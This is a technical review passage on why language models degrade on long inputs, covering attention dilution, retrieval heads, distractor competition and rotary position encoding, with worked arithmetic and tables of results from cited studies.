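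## Does attention spread too thin over long inputs?

Attention dilution is probably the simplest explanation for why models struggle with long inputs. The attention weights in each head sum to one, so adding text reduces the relevant token's weight unless the scores also change. The size of the reduction depends on the number of other tokens and how close their scores are to the relevant token's.

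### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose a user mentions a booking code and asks for it again much later. For simplicity, treat the code as one token with score $s$, and let $K$ other tokens each score $D$ lower. Softmax then gives the code a weight of

$$a = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + K e^{s-D}} = \frac{1}{1 + K e^{-D}}$$

Only the gap $D$ matters, because $e^s$ cancels. With a gap of 5, each other token gets $e^{-5}$, or about 0.0067, times the code's weight. A hundred of them together get 0.67 times the code's weight, so the code's weight is 1/1.67, or 0.60. With 1,000 other tokens it is 0.13, and with 10,000 it is 0.015. The code's score is the same in all three cases, but its weight falls because the weights must sum to 1 and more tokens share that total.

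A token keeps a weight of at least 0.9 only if $K e^{-D}$ is at most 1/9, so the gap $D$ must be at least $\log(9K)$ (natural log). That is 9.1 for 1,000 other tokens and 13.7 for 100,000. The required gap grows slowly, by only 4.6 for a text 100 times as long. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Let's (not) just put things in Context* that a gap of this size is enough even if the other tokens have different scores, as long as the highest of those scores is at least that far below the token's own.

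In real text, some tokens score much closer to the relevant token than others do. Suppose 1,000 unrelated tokens each score 10 below the booking code, which has a weight of 0.96. If the user then mentions three old booking codes that each score only 1 below the right one, the weight on the right code drops to 0.47. It would take about 24,000 more unrelated tokens to lower it that far. Liu (2026) makes this point about near-copies in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, and also found that the attention left on the evidence predicts small models' errors far better than length does. High-scoring distractors would also explain why, in the *Lost in the Middle* experiments, the nine most relevant distractors reduced Claude-1.3's accuracy more than the next twenty did.

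More competing tokens also make it more likely that one of them scores very high by chance. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, model this by drawing the competing tokens' scores from a normal distribution. The highest of $N$ such scores grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log N}$, so the relevant token's score has to grow at least that fast. $N$ is the "effective distractor count", which includes only tokens with a realistic chance of scoring near the relevant one. This bound considers only the highest-scoring competing token. If the same model adds up the contributions of all of them, the relevant token's score again has to grow with $\log N$, which is faster.

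### Must attention always spread out?

A model might learn gaps wide enough for any length. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that this is impossible for a transformer under four assumptions:

- The vocabulary is finite.
- Every layer computes a continuous function.
- The heads apply softmax to the whole input.
- The temperature, a number that divides the scores before softmax, is fixed above zero.

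A finite vocabulary provides only finitely many starting vectors, so their size has a limit. Continuous layers turn vectors of limited size into other vectors of limited size. Attention only averages vectors, so it can't exceed that limit either, however long the text is. The scores in any given head therefore stay within a fixed range. If the range has width $\delta$ and the temperature is $\theta$, the weight on any one of $n$ tokens is at most

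$$\frac{1}{n}\, e^{\delta/\theta}$$

which goes to zero as $n$ grows.

Thin attention eventually produces wrong answers too. For example, a model with a single attention head might have to report the largest number in a list that contains one 9 and many 3s. As more 3s are added, the head's output approaches its output for a list of only 3s. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so at some length the two outputs become identical, and the model must get one of the lists wrong.

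Veličković and colleagues trained a network with one attention head on a similar task, using lists of up to 16 items and ten possible answers. It scored 98.6% on lists of 16 items, 89.7% on 128, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Its attention spread more evenly across the items as the lists grew. However, training included no lists longer than 16 items, so the unfamiliar length may also have lowered accuracy.

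The theorem doesn't establish that dilution matters at the lengths people use, because that depends on $\delta$. The researchers measured it in two of Google's small open models while each read about 4,000 tokens of code. The average spread of scores across heads was 5.7 in Gemma 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 7B. A head with a spread of 5.7 can put at most about 7% of its attention on any one of 4,000 tokens. But the widest spread in Gemma 2B was 14.8, which would at best let a head keep half its attention on one token among 2.6 million. For the widest spread in Gemma 7B, 32.7, the equivalent is over 100 trillion tokens. Both figures unrealistically assume that every other token has the lowest possible score. Still, the theorem alone gives little reason to expect dilution to be a problem at a million tokens in the heads with the widest spreads.

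### Making attention sharper

If the required gap grows with the logarithm of the length, one remedy is to scale up the scores at the same rate. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) proposes a scalable softmax that multiplies every score by $s \log n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $s$ is now a scaling factor that each head learns. A token whose score is $D$ below the relevant token's then gets $n^{-sD}$ times its weight, instead of $e^{-D}$ times, and $n$ such tokens together get $n^{1-sD}$ times its weight. That sum shrinks as the text grows, provided the gap is larger than $1/s$. If $s$ is 0.43, a gap of 5 is large enough, and the booking code keeps more than 99% of the weight with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 other tokens. The theorem doesn't apply to scalable softmax because its effective temperature falls toward zero as the text gets longer.

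Nakanishi arrived at the logarithm partly by experiment. He let a small model learn a separate multiplier for each context length, and the learned values closely followed a logarithmic curve. He then trained models with 162 million parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens and tested whether they could find a seven-digit number in longer texts. Models with scalable softmax still found the number fairly reliably at about ten times the training length, where models with standard softmax failed. At 8,000 tokens, the standard models put almost no attention on the number.

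This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dilution, though. Before testing, Nakanishi changed a setting of the position encoding by a factor of 50 without retraining, and the standard model then got worse even on short texts. Some of scalable softmax's advantage may therefore come from being less affected by that change. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) provides broader support, since scalable softmax improved performance on longer texts with almost every position encoding tested there. Adding scalable softmax after most or all of a model's training helps much less than using it from the start.

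Veličković and colleagues tried a more modest fix, lowering the temperature when a head's attention is spread out. It raised their network's accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% on lists of 1,024 items, and from 12.4% to 14.0% on lists of 16,384. They call the method ad hoc and say their theorem still applies to it. They suggest exploring designs that break the theorem's assumptions, for example by limiting heads to nearby text or dropping the requirement that attention weights sum to one.

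Sharper attention helps only if the right token already has the highest score. If an old booking code scores slightly higher than the current one, sharpening moves even more weight to the old code. Ghaffari and colleagues warn about this problem. For the same reason, Veličković and colleagues advise against simply setting a trained model's temperature to zero. Sharpening suppresses unrelated text fairly easily, but tokens that score close to the right one remain a problem.

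### What happens when attention is restored?

Bansal and colleagues measured both attention and accuracy in Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. In one task, the model had to find the one faulty entry in a log of bank transfers, such as a payment that made a balance negative. In the other, it had to find a bug they had inserted into a large code repository. They varied the number of transfers or the amount of surrounding code, and recorded how much attention went to the faulty entry or line, averaged over all heads and layers.

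They also tried to restore the lost attention. The model read the input once and stored its keys and values as usual. The researchers then briefly trained it to predict short stretches of that same input, changing only the weights that produce queries. Nothing in this training marked which tokens mattered, but it often increased attention on the relevant ones. The table compares the model after this training with the same model without it, which could write out its reasoning before answering.

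| Task | Input (tokens) | Attention, untrained | Accuracy, untrained | Attention, after query training | Accuracy, after query training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank log | 512 | 0.46 | 36.0% | 0.42 | 28.0% |
| Bank log | 2,536 | 0.22 | 6.0% | 0.41 | 14.4% |
| Bank log | 5,120 | 0.11 | 2.5% | 0.36 | 10.0% |
| Bank log | 9,560 | 0.04 | 1.0% | 0.25 | 8.4% |
| Code | 512 | 0.64 | 50.0% | 0.58 | 45.7% |
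| Code | 2,050 | 0.38 | 21.6% | 0.51 | 41.6% |
| Code | 7,450 | 0.26 | 17.2% | 0.42 | 28.0% |
| Code | 10,000 | 0.12 | 10.0% | 0.35 | 20.2% |

In the untrained model, attention and accuracy both fall as the bank log gets longer. This alone is weak evidence, since a longer log also contains more transfers to check. The query training is more informative because it changes attention at a fixed length. It raised both attention and accuracy at every length above 512 tokens, and slightly lowered attention on the shortest inputs, where accuracy also fell.

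The recovery was only partial. As the bank log grew from 512 to 2,536 tokens, the trained model's attention on the faulty entry hardly changed (0.42 to 0.41), but its accuracy fell from 28.0% to 14.4%. Dilution, at least as measured by average attention, can't explain that drop. The training also altered the queries in every layer, so it could have improved the answers in some way unrelated to the attention on the faulty entry.

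Bansal and colleagues also explain why longer reasoning may not help. Each token the model writes gets information from the text through the same attention heads. If those heads put only 1% of their weight on the faulty entry, little of its content reaches the new token. In their experiments, written reasoning improved accuracy on short inputs but made almost no difference on the longest ones.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed attention more directly, by adding a fixed bonus to the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before softmax. They suspected that these tokens help carry context across a sentence. In the two models where they report the figures, attention on these tokens rose by 16% and 24%. Performance barely changed. GPT-2 and a Llama model with about a billion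 parameters showed no reliable improvement at any distance. OPT-1.3B, an older model from Meta, improved by an average of 1.6 points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens but got slightly worse beyond that, so the net effect was about zero. A larger Llama model seemed to get worse, but the researchers ran it only twice.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model is doing and doesn't control it. This goes further than their experiment supports, because they didn't increase attention on the evidence. Extra weight on a comma mostly adds more of the comma's value vector and takes weight from other tokens, including the ones the model needs, so the dilution account would hardly predict an improvement. The texts were also at most 512 tokens long, and the researchers confirmed the shift in attention only for tokens five positions back.

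They also draw on a memory test in which a model had to prefer the right name out of four. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name first in 84.0% of trials, and the smaller Llama model did so in 58.5%. Attention had declined less with distance in OPT-1.3B, so this is the result one would expect if attention mattered, although they present it as evidence against that. Both models did better at 80 tokens than at 10, which is harder to reconcile with the dilution account, but the spacing between the names also changed.

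The two studies are therefore compatible. Bansal and colleagues raised attention on the right tokens but also changed other things. Dangal and Shakya changed only attention, but they directed it to tokens that didn't contain the answer. A cleaner test would add the bonus only to the relevant tokens of a long input, change nothing else, and measure how much accuracy recovers.

Other interventions suggest that a model needs to attend to the evidence, but that the size of an attention weight is a poor guide to its effect. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, blocked attention from the answer options to the passage, and accuracy fell by an average of 26.8 points across 21 models. But blocking attention is much more drastic than thinning it. In *Learning What Matters*, Allchin (2026) hid parts of the context to see which ones changed the answer, and found that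 models attend to outdated facts that the answer doesn't depend on. In *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), limiting what about 1% of heads could read from the context recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors across four tasks. A small number of heads may therefore cause much of this loss, which we wouldn't expect if the cause were attention thinning across the whole model.

### Is dilution a form of load?

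The case for calling this load is that attention weight within a head has a fixed total, so it fits the psychologists' definition of a shared resource exactly. Its formula also allows the precise predictions that resource explanations often lack. There is something like intrinsic load too. If one head has to read eight facts at once and treats them equally, each gets at most an eighth of the weight, with or without irrelevant text around them. Irrelevant text that takes weight from all eight would then be extraneous load.

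Attention is limited at each token, but it isn't used up. A head that has spread its attention over 10,000 tokens has a full total of one to distribute again at the next token. A resource can be limited without being depleted, as desk space is, and the shared-resource explanation of human memory requires only that kind of limit.

A stronger objection is that attention has no single total. The Llama model with about a billion parameters has 16 layers of 32 heads, so it has 512 separate totals for each token. The weight one head gives to a parcel count doesn't reduce the weight another head can give to an address. Two tasks compete for attention only where they rely on the same head at the same token, and the model can also process them at different tokens. The load account needs different demands to draw on one shared capacity, which softmax doesn't provide.

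The limit also disappears when the scores are far enough apart. A token that scores 20 higher than a million others keeps 99.8% of a head's weight. GPT-6 Astra's nearly perfect retrieval at similar lengths shows that models can avoid serious dilution on some tasks, whether through wide gaps or a different attention design. How much weight an extra token takes from the target depends on how closely their keys resemble each other, so thousands of unrelated words may take almost none while one old booking code takes nearly half. In psychology, errors that depend on resemblance are usually a sign of interference, the main rival to the resource explanation.

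On balance, dilution looks more like interference within many separate heads than like load on a single capacity, but it could still produce results that look like load. Dilution alone could explain why the model that plans delivery routes does worse with twelve orders than with three, because twelve orders contain more similar addresses, which draw attention away from the right one. If the model also has to count fragile parcels, dilution predicts a further loss only if the text about parcels attracts attention in the heads that locate addresses. The load account predicts a loss from the counting itself, even when the prompt contains the same text about parcels with and without the counting task.

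## Do models fail to find the information, or fail to use it?

Suppose an order in the delivery example includes a note that the shop is closed on Mondays, and the model plans a Monday delivery. The model may have failed to find the note, which would be a retrieval failure. Or it may have found the note but not applied it to the schedule, which would be a failure of readout, the step that turns found information into an answer.

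On the retrieval account, long-context failures happen because the model misses passages. If so, a model that can recite the note should plan the route as well as it would from a short input. Accuracy alone can't test this. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) compares a model's answers under four conditions: no evidence, the evidence alone, the full context, and passages chosen by a search program. The comparison measures how much the long context lowers accuracy, but a wrong answer in the full context could still come from failing to find the evidence or failing to use it.

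### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the part of a model that finds information. They gave models the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a sentence in a long text, and recorded where each attention head put its largest weight as the model wrote each token of its answer. They counted how often that weight fell on the same token in the hidden sentence, so a head that matched nine tokens of a ten-token sentence scored 0.9. Only 3% to 6% of heads averaged above 0.1, and Wu and colleagues call these retrieval heads.

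They then switched off the top 20 retrieval heads in a version of Llama 2 7B, and accuracy on the test was 63.6%, compared with 94.7% when they switched off 20 random heads. Without those retrieval heads, the model still wrote fluently, but it recommended going to the beach when the hidden sentence recommended a sandwich in Dolores Park. In Mistral 7B, another small open model, switching off 100 retrieval heads cut accuracy on school maths problems from 45.1% to 2.0% when the model wrote out its reasoning. Switching off 100 random heads cut it to 21.3%. Losing its retrieval heads made little difference when the model answered exam questions directly from what it had learned in training.

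Models need these heads to look things up, but failing on a long input doesn't necessarily mean that the heads missed the right passage. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, gave models 100 pairs of random codes and trained simple classifiers to predict from the last token's vector which pair the question was about. At some layer the classifier was nearly always right, even on questions the model got wrong. But a model can encode that the answer is in pair 47 without having retrieved the code stored there.

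Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DySCO*, found something similar when Qwen3-8B had to trace a path through a list of links. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the retrieval heads still ranked the correct link in the top 5%, although the attention weight on it had shrunk sharply. (The top 5% of a long list does include many wrong links.)

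Ye and colleagues then used the retrieval heads to pick out relevant tokens and raised those tokens' scores in every head. This required no training and improved results at 128,000 tokens by up to 25% in relative terms on two benchmarks, one of them MRCR. It is close to the experiment that was missing from the evidence on dilution, because it raises attention on text that probably matters without changing the model's weights. It also makes finding and using harder to separate, because the retrieval heads had often located the right text, but their signal was too weak for the rest of the network to use it well.

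Training can strengthen retrieval too, though the gains are small. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer its own answers to those of a copy with its retrieval heads switched off. The model's average score on the HELMET benchmark at 128,000 tokens rose from 46.4 to 48.7. The same training with other heads switched off in the copy raised the score to 47.2.

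### Perfect recitation, worse answers

The most direct test of the retrieval account comes from Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split short problems into evidence and a question, and put filler between the two. The evidence stayed in one block at the start of the input, where it should be easy to find. There were four kinds of problem:

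- adding up three of 50 listed variables
- school maths (GSM8K)
- multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU)
- writing short programs (HumanEval)

In a separate run, the model had to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and any mistake scored zero.

With 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, as many as without filler. But its accuracy on MMLU fell from 63.2% to 39.0% (guessing would give about 25%).

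Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues also tried spaces, placed either between the evidence and the question or in front of both. Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, though the position encoding still placed them 30,000 tokens apart. The table shows how many percentage points Llama-3.1-8B lost compared with no filler.

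| 30,000 tokens of filler | Variable sums | School maths | MMLU | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 85.0 | 12.3 | 24.2 | 47.6 |
| Spaces between evidence and question | 48.0 | 7.0 | 20.2 | 31.7 |
| Spaces before the evidence | 20.0 | 7.1 | 19.4 | 18.3 |
| Masked filler | 50.0 | 19.6 | 21.1 | 50.0 |
| Recitation, with essays | 17.0 | 10.1 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

The MMLU result is the strongest evidence against the idea that models fail to find the information. Accuracy fell by about 20 points whatever the filler, even when the evidence was right next to the question, but recitation of the evidence didn't get worse. The maths result is much weaker evidence, because recitation fell almost as far as accuracy. In the variable sums, essays reduced accuracy far more than spaces did, so the content of the filler mattered there.

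One of their examples shows what a readout failure can look like. A model is given x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, followed by 25,000 spaces, and then has to give x3. It correctly writes that x2 equals 100, but three lines later it writes that it doesn't have the value of x2 and stops without giving x3.

Du and colleagues tested closed models only with spaces, and the results were uneven. GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 points on any task, and Gemini 2.0 did 6.2 points better on school maths with 30,000 spaces than with none. Claude lost 6 points on maths but 67.6 on MMLU, where it fell to 14.6%. That is well below what guessing would score, so it may often have failed to pick an option at all. (Claude's figures for variable sums and programs are identical at every length, which looks like a copying error.) Closed models sometimes refused to recite, and the paper reports no recitation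 scores for them. The claim about perfect retrieval is therefore based on two small open models, each run once.

The recitation test is also limited, because it only shows that a model can find the evidence when prompted to copy it out, one token at a time. The MMLU prompt required the number of the correct option straight away, so the model may have failed to retrieve all at once what it could have copied word by word. The MMLU result therefore shows that being able to retrieve the evidence isn't enough for a good answer, but not that retrieval succeeded each time the model answered wrongly.

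Du and colleagues improved accuracy by having the model recite the evidence first and then answer from a new prompt without the filler. For Mistral 7B with 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised accuracy on school maths from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it scored with no filler. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a set of questions about documents. The gains could come from reciting the evidence, as the retrieval account predicts, or from removing the filler, since the new prompt is also short. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to have the model recite the evidence and then answer with the filler still in its context.

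### Neutral text and contradictory text

In November 2026, Liu replied to Du and colleagues in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asked for the river's code. The surrounding text was either neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or competing sentences of the same form. Liu kept the text's length and the position of the evidence the same.

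Neutral filler barely reduced accuracy. Four of the five small open models stayed at 97% or better up to 4,000 tokens, and Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed at 96% or better up to 32,000. With competing sentences, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy was between 11% and 21% from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

The competing sentences took their subjects at random from 51 nouns, so some of them gave a different code for the river. At 32,000 tokens there were about 50 of these, and nothing in the text marks 4821 as the right code, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens with no contradiction, accuracy was 97% to 100%, even though they were full of codes for other things. Liu's low scores are therefore mostly a result of contradictions in the text. It remains unclear whether merely similar sentences lower accuracy in longer texts, because every text of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least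 one contradiction.

Liu also measured how much attention the evidence kept, using the eight heads that attended to it most in a short context. Over 126,473 trials, this attention measure explained 35% to 58% of the variance in how much the log-probability of the correct code dropped, while the logarithm of the length explained only 2% to 8%. Contradictions seem to account for most of this relationship, since attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variance in texts without them.

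The relation is also nonlinear. Qwen2.5-1.5B's performance barely dropped until attention on the evidence fell to about 0.35, roughly half its short-context level, and then it dropped steeply.

Liu didn't intervene on attention, so the direction of cause is unclear. The model's uncertainty about which of two codes belongs to the river might cause it to split its attention between them. Ye and colleagues' results with their bonus are better evidence that attention makes a difference, although they tested it on other tasks and larger models.

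### Is masking a fair test of length?

Du and colleagues' best evidence for a pure effect of length came from masking the filler, which leaves the model nothing to be distracted by. Liu added a control they had left out, in which the same filler stayed visible. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score fell 46 points when a text of random numbers was masked, but did not fall when the numbers were visible.

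A likely reason is that masking creates a gap in the positions. If the evidence ends at position 100 and the next visible token is at position 30,000, the model has to process a jump that never occurred in training. If this is right, the harm from masking is distinct from the harm from length. The harm from masking varies between models, and was much smaller in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

Masking did lower scores on MMLU when Liu repeated that part of the study with two other models, by 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens. Liu also compared the types of filler on MMLU at 4,096 tokens, using Qwen2.5-1.5B:

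| Filler | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, masked | 53.9% |
| Spaces | 36.0% |

Spaces did far more damage here than text, even though Du and colleagues had chosen them as the least distracting filler. At 2,048 tokens, spaces did no damage. The model may be reacting to the oddness of thousands of spaces in a row. But the result means that some kinds of added length hurt performance, even when they contain nothing that competes with the evidence.

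The remaining evidence is the essays, which are ordinary visible text and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score by 24.2 points. Liu cannot rebut this result, because the comparison with visible text on MMLU stops at 4,096 tokens. Running MMLU with 30,000 tokens of visible neutral text would settle most of the dispute, but nobody in this exchange has done it.

The two papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. Liu tested whether a model can find a code and copy it. The closest task in Du and colleagues' study is recitation, where performance also held up fairly well. The large losses they report are on tasks that require the model to use the evidence, which Liu hardly tested. Liu's evidence on competition also comes from a single artificial task and models with at most 3 billion parameters.

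### How little distracting text it takes

Distractors can hurt a model's performance without contradicting the answer. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, kept the input at 128,000 tokens and varied only its contents. One passage contained the answer to a question. The rest mixed easy filler, such as "The grass is green" repeated, with hard distractors, which were Wikipedia passages on the question's topic that didn't contain the answer.

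Most of the drop in performance came from the first hard distractors added. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, raising the share of hard distractors from zero to 10% caused 58% of the total drop. If every hard distractor did equal harm, that increase would have caused only 10% of it.

Softmax explains the shape of this curve. In the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B, a token in a hard distractor had about 340 times the softmax weight of a token of easy filler. Once hard distractors make up 10% of the text, they account for about 97% of the weight outside the answer passage. On these figures, attention on the answer passage has by then fallen to about a thirty-fifth of its level with no hard distractors, so adding more can reduce it only slightly further. Gao and colleagues also tried sharpening attention by lowering the softmax temperature to 0.9, but this reduced accuracy at every mixture.

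Another of their experiments suggests instead that shortening the input itself helps. They started with 131,000 tokens of hard distractors and random Wikipedia passages, and shortened the input to 47,000 in two ways. One removed hard distractors, cutting them from about 102,000 tokens to 21,000. The other removed only random passages, so about 26,000 tokens of hard distractors remained throughout. Accuracy rose by about the same amount in both. If the gains came only from reducing competition from hard distractors, removing random passages should have helped much less, even though random passages do compete a little. Removing hard distractors worked better only below 47,000 tokens, as they almost disappeared.

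Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, also found that competition explains part of the loss. Microsoft's small model Phi-2 answered 52.5% of questions exactly right when it saw only the relevant passage, and 24.5% when 19 closely related passages were added. Replacing 15 of the 19 with less related passages of the same length raised this to 30.5%, so most of the loss remained. Four strong distractors were still in the text, though, and Gao and colleagues' curve suggests that a few can cause much of the harm. However, a similar swap with longer passages did not increase the share of questions that Qwen2.5-1.5B answered exactly right.

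Stronger models seem to cope better with irrelevant text. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) used problems with simple facts, such as who went to the kitchen, hidden in up to 32,000 tokens of old books. Arjmandi kept the facts and cut filler until a quarter of the text remained. Scores rose from 19.6% to 27.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 32.5% to 42.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.7 (72.5% to 73.3%) and GPT-5.5 (93.3% to 95.0%). A quarter of the problems had no filler, so these averages somewhat understate the effect of cutting it.

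Even a million tokens of context need not severely reduce a model's performance. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a collection of documents with many near misses, such as a report on the right company for the wrong year, in *Beyond the Needle's Illusion*. Gemini 3 Pro's answers scored 3.55 out of 5 with 64,000 tokens of these documents and 3.28 with a million.

### Which account survives?

Retrieval failure alone can't easily explain why Llama-3.1-8B recites MMLU problems as accurately as before but answers them much less accurately. It also doesn't explain a response that includes the value of x2 and then a statement that the model doesn't have it. Lu and colleagues' classifiers are weaker evidence against this explanation because they detect only where the answer is.

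Length alone doesn't easily explain why random numbers didn't hurt Qwen2.5-1.5B's performance at 32,000 tokens, or why a small change in content greatly reduced performance at a fixed length in Gao and colleagues' study. Length does sometimes matter, as the MMLU results with essays and the gains from removing random passages show. The masking results shouldn't count as evidence for either side until someone separates the effect of the missing text from the effect of the jump in position.

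The effort of ignoring masked filler can't explain the harm it does in Du and colleagues' results, because load has to come from some demand on the model, and masked tokens give it nothing to process. The results do resemble overload in one way. The model fails to use information that is available, which is closer to what psychologists mean by overload than failing to find it.

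## Do models fail at lengths they rarely saw in training?

If masking harms models by creating jumps in position that never occurred in training, ordinary long inputs may cause the same problem. Under this explanation, models do badly with distant text because such distances were rare or absent in training.

### How a model represents distance

Most current models use rotary position encoding, or RoPE. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. Before comparing a query with a key, the model rotates each arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position.

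Suppose one pair turns by 10 degrees per token, and its query and key arrows have length 1 and start pointing the same way. If the key is at position 3 and the query is at position 5, the key arrow turns by 30 degrees and the query arrow by 50. The pair then adds the cosine of the 20-degree difference, 0.94, to the attention score. At positions 103 and 105 the difference is still 20 degrees, because it depends only on the distance between the tokens. At a distance of 18 tokens the arrows point in opposite directions and the pair adds −1. At 36 tokens they line up again, so this pair alone can't distinguish a distance of 36 from 0.

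Models therefore use many pairs that turn at different speeds. The score at distance $d$ is

$$S(d) = \sum_n r_n \cos(\omega_n d + \phi_n)$$

where $\omega_n$ is the speed of pair $n$, and $r_n$ and $\phi_n$ depend on the content of the two tokens. Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, give figures for a typical setup with 64 pairs and Llama 3's settings. Over 32,768 tokens, the fastest pair makes about 5,215 full turns and the slowest makes about a hundredth of one.

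The slower pairs cause problems at new lengths. Suppose a pair takes 20,000 tokens to make a full turn and the model trained on texts of 4,096 tokens. The pair never turned more than 74 degrees in training, so its contribution for aligned arrows stayed between 0.28 and 1. At a distance of 10,000 tokens, its contribution is −1. Training never adjusted the weights for that value, so a relevant token that far away may score lower than an irrelevant one nearby.

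Developers commonly address this by raising the "base", a setting that makes the slow pairs turn even more slowly, or by using YaRN, a method that rescales the slow pairs so that long distances produce more familiar angles.

### Why long distances are rare

Distances that fit inside a model's training window can also be rare in its training data. A text of $L$ tokens contains $L - d$ pairs of tokens at distance $d$. A 2,048-token text therefore has 2,047 pairs of neighbours, 1,024 pairs at distance 1,024, and one pair at distance 2,047. The longest quarter of the distances makes up only about 6% of all pairs. Short documents make the imbalance worse, since a 300-token email contains no distance above 299.

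In *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted the distances between tokens in SlimPajama, a widely used training dataset, with a window of 2,048 tokens. Distances of 1,024 or more made up less than 20% of the total, and those of 1,536 or more made up less than 5%. If every text had filled the window, the figures would have been 25% and 6%, so at this length most of the imbalance arises because any window contains fewer long distances than short ones, and only a little comes from short documents.

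Training on long documents doesn't fully solve the problem either. The review *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) describes an objection from the developers of LongRoPE2, a method for extending context length, that few training samples contain a real dependence between distant tokens. In a novel, for example, the previous paragraph is usually enough to predict the next word.

To test whether rarity matters, An and colleagues trained two 1.3-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on windows of 2,048 tokens and the other on 4,096. They defined a model's effective length as the longest input in which it could find at least two of four hidden six-digit numbers. The model with the larger window reached an effective length of 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the other needed about a trillion. But by the time each model reached an effective length of 1,280, its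 training had included about 100 billion pairs of tokens 1,280 positions apart. The number of such pairs predicted effective length better than the total amount of training did.

They then devised a method called STRING, which replaces the longest distances with shorter, better-trained ones while the model runs, without changing its weights. In a 128K window, a token 120,000 tokens away is treated as if it were about 76,000 away, while nearby tokens keep their true distances. Across seven models, the average score for finding the hidden numbers rose from 67.8% to 85.7%. On RULER, a benchmark of retrieval, tracing, counting and question answering, Llama 3.1 70B improved from 66.6 to 81.7 at 128K.

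Qwen2 72B gained even more, from 53.7 to 84.6, but its training texts had at most 32,768 tokens, according to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024). Most of the distances that STRING removed, and many of their replacements, were therefore new to the model rather than rare, unless rescaling had already brought them into the range it saw in training.

### What longer training achieves

The best evidence since then comes from *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025). Yang, Yu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on longer and longer texts and tested it on RULER after each stage, without changing the architecture or the test.

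| Longest training texts (tokens) | Score at 4K | Score at 32K | Score at 64K | Score at 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 96.8 | 92.2 | 76.4 | 37.6 |
| 65,536 | 96.5 | 92.5 | 86.7 | 56.0 |
| 131,072 | 96.5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 83.8 |
| 262,144 | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.9 | 87.6 |

The first two stages used the same rotary base, so a change in position encoding can't explain the rise from 37.6 to 56.0. In the last stage, the score at 128K rose by nearly four points, even though inputs of that length already fitted in the previous window. One would expect this if rare distances are undertrained, because a text of 131,072 tokens contains only 11,072 pairs of tokens 120,000 apart, whereas one of 262,144 contains 142,144. However, the score at 64K fell by one point.

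However, each stage also added more training, and the data included exercises such as finding a paragraph by keyword and putting shuffled paragraphs back in order. The model was therefore trained on long tasks as well as on long distances between tokens.

Mehta, Yin and Durrett (2026) came closer to separating the two in *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*. They trained models on short texts but numbered the tokens with random gaps, so that consecutive tokens might have positions 5, 19 and 42. This exposed the models to large distances between positions without using long texts. One test was BABILong, where a question depends on three facts scattered through a long passage. With training texts of up to 8K tokens, Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.0% at 128K after ordinary training, 67.2% after training with YaRN, and 83.9% after training with YaRN and random gaps.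 On LongBench v2, which uses real documents, the gaps added only 1.5 points on average for the same model.

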